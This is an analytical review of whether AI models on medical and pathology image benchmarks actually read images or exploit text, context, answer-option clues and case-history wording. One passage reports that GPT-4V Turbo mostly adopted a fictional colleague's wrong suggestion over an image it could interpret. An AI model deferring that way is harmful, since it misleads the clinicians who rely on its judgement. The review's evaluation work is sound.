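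A study of colposcopy (examination of the cervix with a magnifying instrument) has a similar problem. *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy* reports that knowing the cytology result raised sensitivity from 51.1% to 63.7% and specificity from 63.5% to 76.6%. The initial cytology had also contributed to the final diagnosis, which may have inflated the difference, as the paper acknowledges.

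Ferrara's results suggest that clinical information has a small effect on labels when a panel decides but can have a large one when a single pathologist does. The number of growths with a seven-vote majority rose by only two once the pathologists had all the information, but individual pathologists changed their initial diagnosis in 2 to 23 cases. An AI test that relies on one pathologist's reports may therefore contain many labels that depended on the history, especially if it includes many borderline growths.

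In those cases, a model that sees only the slide may be marked wrong for a reasonable reading of the tissue. A model also given the patient's age may be marked right because it applies the same rule of thumb as the pathologist. Staged labelling, as in the REFER protocol, would identify these cases so researchers could score models on them separately.

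## Whether models gain from context by reading the image better or by guessing from text

Researchers can investigate why context raises a model's score by testing the same cases with the image alone, the text alone and both. The model may be guessing if it does nearly as well with the text alone as with both, but it seems to need the image if it fails without it. This comparison is not conclusive, partly because models often refuse to answer when part of the input is missing.

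### GPT-4V Turbo on a medical journal's picture quiz

Buckley and colleagues made this comparison in a 2023 paper, revised in 2024, on how models exploit text. They used 945 cases from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), a quiz that gives a picture and five possible answers for each case. Some cases ask only for the diagnosis, and others add a long clinical description. The main model was GPT-4V Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023.

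| Input | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 37% | 34–40% |
| Text alone | 48% | 44–51% |
| Image and text | 63% | 60–66% |

Random guessing would score 20%. Context added 26 points and the image added 15, so the text contributed more than the image.

GPT-4V Turbo could have reached 63% without combining text and image, by solving some cases from the text alone and others from the image alone. Its scores with a single source were 37% and 48%. If it solved entirely different cases from each source, the total would be 85%, and if the two sets overlapped only by chance, about 67%. Only a score above 85% would prove that some cases needed both sources.

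The results by text length fit this explanation. The model did as well from the image alone as from the image and text together when the text was very short, and as well from the text alone when the text was longest. Having both beat having either one alone only at intermediate lengths. Some of those cases may have needed both, but a mix of cases solvable from the image alone and cases solvable from the text alone would produce the same result.

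Two of the paper's examples show different ways a model can exploit text. One question mentioned that the picture showed a rash under ultraviolet light. Without seeing the picture, the model answered erythrasma, a skin infection that doctors identify with an ultraviolet lamp. In the other example, the patient had recently emigrated from Pakistan. From the text alone, the model correctly chose leprosy, partly because the disease is found there, but from the image alone it chose scrofula, a form of tuberculosis. A doctor would use the patient's origin in the same way, so an answer from text can be good clinical reasoning even though it doesn't show how well the model reads images.

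GPT-4V Turbo often declined to answer when the text was uninformative and there was no image. Buckley and colleagues counted these refusals as wrong, though guesses would have been right about a fifth of the time. The 48% score therefore somewhat understates how well the model could do from the text alone, which makes the 15-point gain from adding the image somewhat too high.

Images helped even less in 69 of the journal's long case reports from 2021 and 2022. Adding them to the text either made no difference or lowered the performance of GPT-4V and GPT-4V Turbo. Such reports often describe the scans in words, so the images may have contained little new information.

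### Whether people gained from the text

Buckley and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by word count, and GPT-4V Turbo's accuracy rose by a relative 10.2% with each step up in length. Over nine steps, this compounds to an accuracy about 2.4 times as high in the longest group as in the shortest. Accuracy rose at similar rates for the other models, which date from 2023 and 2024 (8.9% for Gemini Pro 1.0, 9.6% for Llama-3.2-90B and 11.8% for LLaVA-Med-v1.5). The people who answered the quiz on the journal's site averaged 49% and did no better on cases with longer text. Buckley and colleagues conclude that informative text did not improve human performance.

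The long and short texts came with different questions, so the text may still have helped. Editors may, for example, write more when a picture is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose readers could solve 50% of the short-text cases from the picture, but only 30% of the long-text cases, and the long text raised that 30% to 50%. Human accuracy would be the same in both groups, even though the text had added 20 points in the long-text group.

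Newer cases also have more text. GPT-4V scored 89% on the 35 cases published after April 2023 and 79% on the 273 published from 2018 to April 2023, which implies roughly 55% on the older ones. People scored 49% and 51% on the two newer groups, respectively. Other changes in the quiz over 18 years, such as in its difficulty or audience, could have hidden a benefit to people from the text. For example, if editors chose cases that about half of their readers would get right, human accuracy would stay flat however useful the text was.

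The respondents were also journal readers, not radiologists or pathologists working in their own field. They may have included students and doctors from unrelated specialties, and some may have skimmed the longer descriptions. Experiments that gave radiologists the same images with and without clinical history are much better evidence about experts than the quiz, and most found that the history improved performance.

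Comparing cases with long and short texts is an equally poor experiment for models. A better one gave GPT-4V Turbo the same 945 cases with and without the text, and it scored 26 points higher with the text.

Buckley and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague to the 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had solved from the image alone. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the suggested answer 68% of the time. The baseline was 100% only because these cases were selected for correct answers, some of which were probably lucky. If the model either knew the answer or guessed at random among the five options, about 150 of the 348 were lucky, and repeating the test without the suggestion would have given about 66%. The real effect is probably smaller than 73 points, but still large. In many of these cases, the model followed the text over an image it could interpret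 correctly without it.

### PathChat and the effect of refusals

PathChat, which Lu and colleagues published in June 2024, is a better candidate for a model that uses both the image and the text. It answered 105 questions, each with an image and ten possible diagnoses from the same organ system. It got 82 right (78.1%) without clinical context in the prompt and 94 (89.5%) with it.

The 78.1% is already good evidence that PathChat could read these images, since random guessing would score 10% and, apart from the image, the model had only the answer options to go on. However, the conditions were favourable. *A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology* (2025), which describes a successor to PathChat, notes that the original achieved its accuracy on expert-selected regions and multiple-choice questions.

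Lu and colleagues describe PathChat's accuracy with the context but no image as "substantially lower" and give the number only in a chart. PathChat probably did need the image, but its training may also have lowered the score. The training included examples that taught it to decline questions about an image when none was provided, so it may have declined some questions in this test even where the text pointed clearly to the diagnosis.

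The source of the 12 additional right answers is less clear. The pathologist who wrote the clinical summaries knew each diagnosis and devised an age, sex, symptoms and scan findings to fit, so the summaries may have indicated the answer more clearly than real records would. Some of the gain could come from eliminating options. The options for every kidney and bladder case, for example, include nephroblastoma, a tumour of young children that an adult's age would practically rule out.

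Weaker models also improved a lot with the same summaries. LLaVA 1.5, a general-purpose model from 2023, rose from 25.7% to 50.5%, and LLaVA-Med, a medical model from the same year, rose from 14.3% to 28.6%. With the image alone, LLaVA-Med did hardly better than chance, so its improvement probably came mostly from the text.

Refusals had a large effect on GPT-4V's results. Lu and colleagues tested it in February 2024 on the 52 cases with publicly available slides. It often replied that it couldn't interpret a pathology image, and they counted a question as wrong if it still refused after three attempts. They also report its accuracy on only the questions it answered.

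| GPT-4V | Image alone | Image and context |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 28 of 52 | 47 of 52 |
| Right answers | 13 | 33 |
| Accuracy, counting refusals as wrong | 25.0% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 46.4% | 70.2% |

Context seems to have raised GPT-4V's score by 38.5 points. If GPT-4V had answered 47 questions instead of 28 but its accuracy had stayed at 46.4%, the score would have risen by 17 points, to 42%. Counting the improvement in accuracy first instead attributes 26 points to fewer refusals. So roughly half of the apparent benefit of context came from GPT-4V refusing fewer questions. This is approximate, because the questions it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

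GPT-4V was much better at recalling medical facts than at reading slides when asked open-ended questions about the same 52 cases. It correctly answered 88.5% of questions on topics such as treatment and prognosis, compared with 80.3% for PathChat, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions about what the tissue looked like, GPT-4V scored 22.8% and PathChat 73.3%. Refusals again lowered GPT-4V's scores, but they were too few to explain the 50-point gap.

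### Newer models with the images removed

Asadi and colleagues tested much stronger models in early 2026. These were GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from November 2025, and Gemini-2.5-Pro from earlier that year. They removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and kept the prompts unchanged. The prompt for VQA-RAD, a radiology test, still included the instruction to base the answer on the visual evidence. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, with figures for individual benchmarks ranging from 60% to 99%.

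This ratio can be high even when a model guesses at random. The version of VQA-RAD in the study consists of 430 yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 50 / 70 = 71% of its accuracy, although the text had given it no information.

The chest X-ray test by Lotfinia and colleagues shows a similar pattern. MedGemma-27B-text, a 2025 model that accepts only text, answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, compared with 69.4% for Gemma-4-26B, a 2026 model that had the X-rays. But on the questions that required the image, the text-only model's balanced accuracy was 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

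A fairer measure subtracts the score for random guessing from both accuracies before dividing them. The table shows this measure for three of the models on MicroVQA, a test on microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, using results from Asadi and colleagues. Each question has five options, so random guessing scores 20%.

| Test and model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
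|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro could therefore achieve more than half of their above-chance success from text alone. The figures for Gemini-3-Pro are much lower and contradict the paper's statement that every model scored more without images than the images then added, since Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. These figures come from a different part of the study and may reflect separate runs. Gemini-3-Pro may also have declined to answer more often because the image was missing, which would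 lower its score without images but wouldn't show that it depended more on them.

Pathology tests give a similar result. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from five of them. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 46.9% for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, and from 76.0% to 53.5% for Gemini-3-Pro. Both models kept about 70% of their accuracy, but random choice would score 32.2% on average. Of the accuracy above that level, GPT-5.4 kept 41% and Gemini-3-Pro kept 49%. Both models have successors, which may behave differently.

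*OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced images with blank ones instead of leaving them out, and accuracy dropped by roughly 25% for all five models tested. Their reasoning scores, which an AI judge assigned using checklists, dropped more, by 30–51%. Invented descriptions of missing images can look genuine, but the checklist results suggest that a grader who knows what the reasoning should contain can still detect them.

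### Telling the model that the image is missing

The wording of a no-image control can change its result. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images under two prompts. The usual prompt was written as if the image were there. The other added that the image was missing and told the model to give its best guess and its reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt in most categories of question. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, accuracy was higher with the usual prompt in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and equal in 2.

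The researchers suggest that a model that acts as though it has an image also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark, while a model told to guess reasons more cautiously from the question. It's also possible that the extra instruction only changed the style of GPT-5.1's answers. Either way, benchmark designers who look for questions answerable from text alone by telling a model to guess will probably miss some.

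Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can do well on chest X-ray questions without seeing any images. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from September 2024, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On test questions it hadn't seen, it beat all the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could do this only by learning hidden patterns in the wording and answer options that showed which answers tended to be right.

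This shows that a model can top the ReXVQA ranking without seeing an X-ray. The other models may have got their scores differently, since the researchers didn't give them the same 100,000 practice questions. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because the radiologists hadn't studied the benchmark's patterns.

To get a test that requires images, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the images. This method, B-Clean, removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. Those figures overstate how many questions can be answered from the text alone. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so the method would discard about half of a test with no textual clues.

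No model had solved the remaining questions without images. With images, GPT-5.1 got 41.1% of those in MedXpertQA-MM right, about twice the rate for guessing, so the images very probably helped. On MicroVQA it got only 15.4% right, below the rate for guessing. The selection may explain this, because it removes questions where the text suggests the right answer and keeps those where it suggests a wrong one. A model that follows the text will continue to get those wrong.

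### What a high score without the image leaves open

If a model scores well in the no-image control, a high score with the images is poor evidence that it read them. But the control can't show how the model answered when it had the images, because it may have used a different method.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without images and 75 with them. The gain is 5 points whether the model kept all 70 right answers and added 5, or lost 15 and gained 20. In the second case, the images changed the outcome of 35 questions. When the model gets a question right both with and without the image, it may have found the answer in the text, in the image or in both when it had the image. Replacing the image with another patient's would help to show which it used.

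*PathoJev* (October 2026) shows how misleading the no-image score can be when comparing two models. It introduces a smaller pathology model (9B) and a larger one (27B) and tests both on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. It also tests them on pairs of slides with the same statement, which is true for one slide and false for the other, so the text can't help. The last row of the table gives the area under the ROC curve for these pairs, where 0.5 is chance.

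| | PathoJev-9B | PathoJev-27B |
|---|---|---|
| PathVQA with images | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| PathVQA without images | 62.1% | 86.2% |
| Paired statements | 0.728 | 0.729 |

The larger model could apparently get more from the text without being any worse at reading slides. Its image gain on PathVQA was 9 points, compared with 33 for the smaller model, so by that measure it seems to depend on images far less. But the two models are equally good at telling the paired slides apart, a task on which a text-only control scored 0.511. The pairs come from a different test, so they don't show whether the larger model used the images in PathVQA.

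The gain from images also depends heavily on the test. For the 9B model, it ranged from 6.7 to 35.5 points on seven benchmarks. On the eighth, a set of 90 questions with clinical descriptions, the model answered three more questions correctly without images. The model was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the questions.

The same problem affects claims about training. Zhang and colleagues compared Patho-R1-7B, a pathology model, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it was built from. On one test, pathology training raised accuracy by 11.5 points with images and by 17.3 points without them, so the gain from adding images shrank by 5.8 points. They call this a "domain training illusion", in which a model becomes better at answering without a matching improvement in its use of images. But the gain would also shrink if Patho-R1 read images better and had learned even more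 facts that let it answer from text. Zhang and colleagues have some separate evidence for their interpretation, since the parts of the image that Patho-R1 gave weight to overlapped less with the regions experts had marked than Qwen's did.

In *ModaLens* (2026), the image lowered the score but clearly affected the answers. The paper tested questions about 14 findings on chest X-rays, with and without the radiologist's report.

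| Input besides the question | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Image | 0.665 |
| Report | 0.770 |
| Image and report | 0.717 |

The model used the image both with and without the report, even though the image gain was negative with the report. Without the report, the image raised balanced accuracy by 0.165, so it contained information the model could use. With the report, adding the image moved some answers away from what the report supported. The correct answers came from the reports themselves, and the paper warns that such a change isn't necessarily a visual error.

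A low score without images doesn't prove that a model reads images well. A model can score close to zero simply because it refuses to answer without an image, as GPT-4V did and as PathChat was trained to do. It may still rely mainly on the text once any image is attached.

### Looking for guesses inside the model

Accuracy can't show how a model reached an answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the internal activity of two openly available models from 2025, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, to find out whether a model given an image sometimes answers as if it had none.

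They first had each model answer questions with and without the image. If the two answers matched and used very similar words, they labelled the with-image answer as mirage-like. If the model had expressed doubt or declined to answer when it lacked the image, they labelled the with-image answer as genuine. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activity while it had the image. They also compared rewordings of the same question about the same image, so that the probes couldn't use the topic to predict the label.

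Simple linear probes that used the main stream of activity between the model's layers correctly classified answers as mirage-like or not in about 57–75% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A classifier that used only the wording of the answers usually did worse, so the internal activity seems to contain some information about this distinction.

Probes that used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image did much better, reaching 98% in one setting. This result is less impressive than it seems because the labels depend on whether the model expressed doubt without the image, and these probes' input included activity from that same answer. They may mostly have detected that the model was declining to answer.

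Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. A model may ignore the image and answer from the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where almost all the questions that produced mirages seemed to require an image. The text of those questions also made Ovis less confident in the right answer, on average, so the text alone seems unlikely to have supplied it. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't alter the internal activity to see whether the answers changed.

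The labels are the weakest part of *Mirage Probes*. A model that guesses pneumonia without an X-ray, then sees pneumonia clearly on the X-ray, may give nearly the same answer both times. The method would label the second answer mirage-like even though the model had read the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that the study didn't test the models with a wrong image, which would help identify such cases. *Mirage Probes* therefore offers some evidence that models with images can answer as if they had none, but it can't show how often they do.

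### Whether text makes the image more useful

If context helps a model read the image better, the image should improve accuracy more when the text is present. In a rough check using the NEJM quiz, the image alone raised GPT-4V Turbo's accuracy from 20%, the rate for random guessing, to 37%, a gain of 17 points. Adding the image to the text raised accuracy from 48% to 63%, a gain of 15 points. By this measure, the text didn't make the image more useful.

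But the text had also left fewer errors for the picture to correct. The picture eliminated 15 of the remaining 52 percentage points of error with text (29%) and 17 of 80 without it (21%), which suggests that it helped more with text. However, GPT-4V Turbo's refusals in the text-only condition make the picture's contribution with text look larger. The quiz therefore gives no clear evidence that the text improved the model's reading of the pictures.

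In *ModaLens*, the image was much less useful when the model also had the report. We would expect this because the report already states what a radiologist saw. The result may not apply to a history that mentions only a cough and a fever, which could direct attention to the lungs without describing them.

*MedReaMM* (August 2026) tested models on patients' records, their images and captions describing the images. Removing any one of the three lowered the models' scores. The paper suggests that models use the captions to help interpret the images, because captions from other patients made them do worse than no captions at all. But scores would also drop if models relied on the captions instead of the images, since a wrong caption would then lead directly to a wrong diagnosis.

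## How much of the answer the supplied text already contains

How often a model can guess the diagnosis correctly depends on how much the text reveals. For organ and signalment, we can use published disease frequencies to estimate roughly how often a model would be right if it ignored the slide and always named the most common tumour for that species and organ.

### Always naming the commonest tumour

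The canine spleen is a good example because vets often remove spleens with lumps, and pathologists have published counts of what they find. The most common tumour is haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels. *Pathological Characterization and Risk Factors of Splenic Nodular Lesions in Dogs* covers 507 pathology reports, of which 165 described a tumour and 99 of those a haemangiosarcoma. A model that answered "haemangiosarcoma" whenever the prompt contained "dog" and "spleen" would be right for 60% of the tumours. *Epidemiology of Splenic Lesions in Dogs Undergoing Splenectomy* covers 682 spleens, and haemangiosarcoma also made up more than half of all tumours in that series.

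The same answer is right much less often if the test includes lumps that aren't tumours. Ziogaite, Contreras and Horgan (2024), in *Incidence of splenic malignancy and hemangiosarcoma in dogs undergoing splenectomy surgery*, reviewed 182 dogs that had their spleens removed because of masses or nodules. Polly, Frederick and Walraven (2026), in *Identification of a solitary splenic mass during surgery for gastric dilatation-volvulus*, reviewed 138 dogs that had their spleens removed during surgery for a swollen, twisted stomach, and found that only 15 had a malignancy of any kind.

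| Spleens in the test | Cases | Score for always answering "haemangiosarcoma" |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours only, from the 507 reports | 165 | 60% |
| Removed because of masses or nodules | 182 | 32% |
| All lesions in the 507 reports | 507 | 20% |
| Removed during stomach surgery | 138 | 11% at most |

For all 507 reports, a better blind answer would be "hyperplasia", a harmless overgrowth of normal tissue, which was the diagnosis in 209 cases (41%). If the test required the exact type, the best answer would be "lymphoid hyperplasia", with 112 cases (22%). The blind score therefore depends on which cases the researchers include and how finely they divide the diagnoses, as well as on how much information the text contains.

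Each further fact improves the guess. In the study by Ziogaite and colleagues, 60% of the 91 dogs that had bled into the abdomen had a malignant lesion, compared with 24% of the 91 that had not. In the series of 682 spleens, Boxers, Labradors and German Shepherds had a higher risk of haemangiosarcoma.

For a test that covers several species and organs, the blind score is a weighted average over the groups:

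blind score = Σ (group's share of all cases) × (share of the group with its commonest diagnosis)

Aubreville and colleagues used 35 veterinary slides from 11 organs, with 13 from the skin, four each from the adrenal gland and spleen, and one or two from each of the others. If each organ's most common tumour appeared just once, always naming that tumour for the organ would get 11 of the 35 right (31%). ChatGPT 5.0 got 10 right when given the slide, signalment and organ, so guessing from the organ alone could account for its whole score.

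That doesn't prove ChatGPT was guessing. The paper doesn't list the diagnoses, and the researchers describe the cases as interesting rather than representative, so common tumours may be rarer among them than in practice. Surfer got only 3 right with the same text, which suggests that knowing the organ isn't enough to guess well.

Naming the organ in the prompt also gave ChatGPT information that it usually could not work out itself. From the slide alone, it identified the right organ in only 10 of the 35 cases, while the pathologist did so in 32. A model that mistakes spleen for liver will consider the wrong list of tumours, however well it describes the cells.

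### DDxBench and SlideSeek

The tissue site could have a similar effect in DDxBench, a set of 150 slides with 52 tumour diagnoses. *A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology* introduced the benchmark along with PathChat+, the successor to PathChat, and SlideSeek, an agent system that uses PathChat+. Every prompt gave the tissue site and the patient's sex, and the paper reports no results without them. The models had to name a diagnosis and two alternatives without being given answer options.

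SlideSeek explored whole slides. The other models received ten tumour regions from each slide, chosen with the help of an automated classifier and human review.

| | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| SlideSeek, whole slide | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| PathChat+, ten regions | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| PathChat, ten regions | 72.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten regions | 46.7% | 66.0% |
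| GPT-4o, ten regions | 46.0% | 70.7% |
| Fixed answers for each organ, no slide (estimate) | 40% | 77% |

The estimate in the last row comes from the benchmark's list of 52 diagnoses, which cover about 21 organs. Nine of these organs have only one diagnosis on the list. The only liver tumour, for example, is hepatocellular carcinoma. If the 150 slides are spread evenly over the diagnoses, giving the same answer every time for an organ would be right for 21 / 52 = 40% of slides. Three fixed answers per organ would include the right one for 40 / 52 = 77%. If the prompts named only a broad region, such as the urinary tract, one fixed answer per region would score 19%.

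GPT-4o's first diagnoses were therefore hardly better than a list of fixed answers, and its 95% interval of 38–54% includes 40%. But the fixed answers draw on the benchmark's list, which GPT-4o didn't have, so its score may reflect some reading of the images. PathChat+ and SlideSeek did so much better than the fixed answers that they must have obtained a lot of information from the slides.

The site can also influence SlideSeek before the system reaches a diagnosis. A supervising model forms its first hypotheses from the site, the patient's sex and a small overview of the slide. It then sends other agents to examine particular regions, and the system looked at an average of about 47 regions per slide. In one skin case, the system narrowed the diagnosis to Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer, or a lymphoma. A pathologist approved of this, noting that small cell carcinoma is exceedingly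 rare in the skin. This was a sound use of the site, because similar-looking cells in the lung would make small cell carcinoma a leading candidate.

For the same reason, SlideSeek's 80% isn't comparable with GIANT's 32.3% on cancer types, which GIANT scored without any patient information. The difference may come partly from PathChat+ and partly from the site.

### What the answer options give away

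Multiple-choice options can reveal the organ even if the prompt leaves it out. All ten options in each PathChat question came from the same organ system, so the options supplied the organ system even in the condition "without clinical context". Because both conditions included this information, comparing them understates how much clinical context raises scores.

Mixing organs among the options would cause a different problem, because if a liver slide came with one liver tumour and nine tumours from elsewhere, recognising the liver would be enough to answer. In *CaseScope*, Zhang and colleagues drew the wrong options mainly from related diseases and the same organ system, including the classic look-alike where there was one. Most of the open models still did worse without the line naming the site. The site may have ruled out a few options, since some related diseases occur in other parts of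 the body, or it may have helped the models interpret the tissue.

The wording of the answer options can also matter. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models different parts of each of 7,706 questions from six medical image tests, including the NEJM quiz. Random guessing would score about 22%.

| What the model received | Average of 13 open model set-ups | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
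| Options only | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 52.3% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 73.3% |

With no question and no image, the models beat guessing by 8 to 10 percentage points. A small model that Wang and colleagues trained on the options of other questions beat guessing by much more on one of the six tests, MedThinkVQA, scoring 57.8% against 20%. One clue is option length. The correct answer is the single longest option in 277 of that test's 720 questions, so always choosing the longest would score at least 38%.

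To test whether such clues affect ordinary models, the researchers edited questions that contained them. They lengthened a wrong option, for example, so that the correct one no longer stood out. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions and judged 142 valid, with minor concerns about the other eight. The average change in accuracy covers 17 model set-ups, which had the images and the full question before and after the edits.

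| Clue removed | Questions | Average change | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option longer than the rest | 306 | −6.58 points | −1.8 points |
| Correct option alone in specifying a location, direction or similar detail | 101 | −4.77 points | −0.5 points |
| Wrong options with sweeping words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points | −1.4 points |

Models might choose a lengthened wrong option because the added text makes it more plausible, so the researchers also shortened only the correct option and showed the models the options alone. The models then chose the correct option 6.79 points less often, which supports length as the cause.

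The losses were measured only on questions chosen because they contained a clue, so the effect on a whole test would be smaller. GPT-5.4 was the least affected of the 17 set-ups by the length clue, and each of its three losses could be due to chance. Most of its 61.6% score without images must come from something else, such as the medical content of the questions.

Wang and colleagues then built a test of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, by filtering and repairing questions from three of the six collections. Accuracy was 5.21% with the question and options but no image, and 12.33% with the options alone. Most of the source questions have five options, so a model with no useful information should score around 20%. Both scores are below that, so they don't show that the text no longer contained clues.

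The likely reason is that the researchers chose questions partly for their difficulty and for how much they seemed to depend on the image. Such a filter keeps questions where the text points to a wrong answer, as with the B-Clean method. Consistent with this explanation, models scored 28.47% with the image and options but only 26.59% when they also had the question text, so the text seems to have lowered their scores slightly.

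Problems with the questions or their data also contributed to the low scores. Medical experts examined 70 of the models' errors and attributed 29 mainly to such problems and 36 to mistakes in perception or reasoning. The test is much harder to answer from text, but a low score on it doesn't reflect poor image reading alone.

Removing the text from the prompt can still leave text in the image. Wang and colleagues found 65 cases in which this text, such as a label or panel title, revealed or strongly suggested the answer. Such cases are rare, but a model could score well on them in an image-only test just by reading the words.

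### When an expert has already done the looking

A morphological description contains more of the answer than any list of options does. The expert who wrote it has already found the relevant part of the slide and recognised the features there, so a model given the description is tested only on getting from those findings to a diagnosis.

In the veterinary study, both agents did far better from descriptions than from the slide alone, but the descriptions also identified the organ. A fairer baseline is their performance when given the slide, signalment and organ. With those, ChatGPT got 10 right and Surfer got 3, while each got 24 right from descriptions.

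Liao and colleagues found a similar difference between reasoning from written findings and recognising them in an image. In radiology, experts' written findings also raised scores in DDx-TRACE.

High scores on described cases are therefore good evidence of medical knowledge. They would also be useful evidence about a system in which a pathologist writes the findings and a model suggests diagnoses. But they provide little evidence about whether the model could have identified those findings itself.

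Even a list that mixes true and false findings can reveal much of the answer. In one *CaseScope* task, models judged four statements about each case's tissue at low magnification and four at high magnification. In each set, two statements were true and described essential features of the correct disease, while two were false and described features of diseases that resemble it. The statements named neither the disease nor the site, and simple clues in their wording predicted the answers no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 93.2% of the statements correctly with the images and 83.0% without them.

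Guessing would score 50%, so Claude kept about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy without seeing the tissue. This may be because the two true statements describe the same disease, so a model with good medical knowledge could look for the pair that fits together. The task was meant to check whether models see the findings behind a diagnosis, but a strong model can apparently do much of the task by reasoning about the text.

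The images still raised the scores of the four proprietary models by 10.2 to 19.5 points, but the 28 open models gained a median of only 3.4 points. The statements therefore account for most of what many of the open models got right.

An arrow on an image gives the same kind of help, but less of it, because it shows where an expert has already located the abnormality. Wang and colleagues removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images in which they pointed to findings relevant to the answer. The change in average accuracy was small, ranging from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 0.2 across the four families of models.

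Radiologists seem to benefit more than AI models from knowing where to look, judging by experiments that told radiologists where the patient had pain. The comparison is loose because the models also had the question text and could often answer without the image. But telling a model where a finding is won't help much if the model can't interpret it.

### Case histories and real request forms

The person who writes a case history for a test usually knows the diagnosis. This can make the history more informative than a real one even if every word in it is true, because the writer decides which facts to mention.

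Suppose one patient in ten has a tropical infection, and 90% of patients with the infection have travelled recently, compared with 20% of those without it. Recent travel then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so learning that a patient has travelled raises the probability of infection from 10% to 33%.

Now suppose the writer always mentions travel for infected patients who have travelled, but for only a quarter of the other travellers, because it has nothing to do with their disease. Travel then appears in 90% of the histories of infected patients and 5% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 18, and the probability of infection rises to 67%. A model that has learned how such histories are written can benefit from the writer's choice of facts, a clue that a routine record wouldn't provide.

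Wang and colleagues removed or neutralised background details, such as travel, ethnicity, occupation and drug use, in 302 questions. The average effect was small, ranging from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3 across model families. The researchers changed only details they considered unnecessary for the answer and left the core medical content unchanged. The result suggests that incidental details have little effect on average, but it doesn't show how much models gain from a writer's choice of symptoms and test results.

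Real requests are often much less helpful. *Assessment of Reason for Exam Imaging Reporting and Data System (RI-RADS)* graded hospital inpatients' imaging requests for completeness. Of these, 53% got a D, which indicates significant deficiencies, and 92% got a C, D or X, the three low grades. Requests for routine examinations were more likely to be incomplete, perhaps because their purpose seemed obvious to the requesting doctor.

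Information can also be lost or changed before the doctor's order reaches the radiologist. *Project to Improve the Transcription of Clinical Order Information* compared the original orders with what staff had entered into the radiology department's computer system. In 40% of the sampled records, the reason for the examination didn't match the order.

In a 2018 study by Lacson and colleagues, which Castillo and colleagues summarise, four readers reviewed 315 scans (MRI of the lower spine and CT of the abdomen and pelvis), first with the imaging request and then with the doctors' notes as well. Incomplete or inaccurate information in the request could have affected the interpretation of 135 scans (43%). The figure is a judgement of potential effect, so it doesn't mean 43% of the reports were wrong.

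In another study in the same review, radiographers and sonographers added details such as when the symptoms began. Radiologists rated the additions important in 173 of 250 examinations. A patient's full history may therefore be available in the hospital even if the request omits it.

Whether a well-written history is realistic depends on how a hospital would use the model. A model that receives only the request form would probably do worse than it did in testing. One that can read the patient's notes might have as many relevant facts as a published history, but it would have to find them among many irrelevant ones. Loy and Irwig found that radiologists gained less from real clinical information than from invented information, which suggests that the source of the history matters for people too.

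### Recalling a published case

The case may also have been in the model's training data. Many tests use cases from journals, and the published version usually gives the diagnosis along with the history. If the model was trained on that version, a distinctive history could be enough for it to recall the diagnosis. Like clues in the text, this would raise the model's score when no image is supplied, but it wouldn't help with a new patient.

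The evidence on recall is indirect and doesn't suggest a large effect. On the NEJM quiz, GPT-4V scored higher on cases published after April 2023 than on those from the five years before. Recall should usually favour older cases, which have had more time to enter training data. But the newer cases had longer texts, which could have hidden a benefit from recall.

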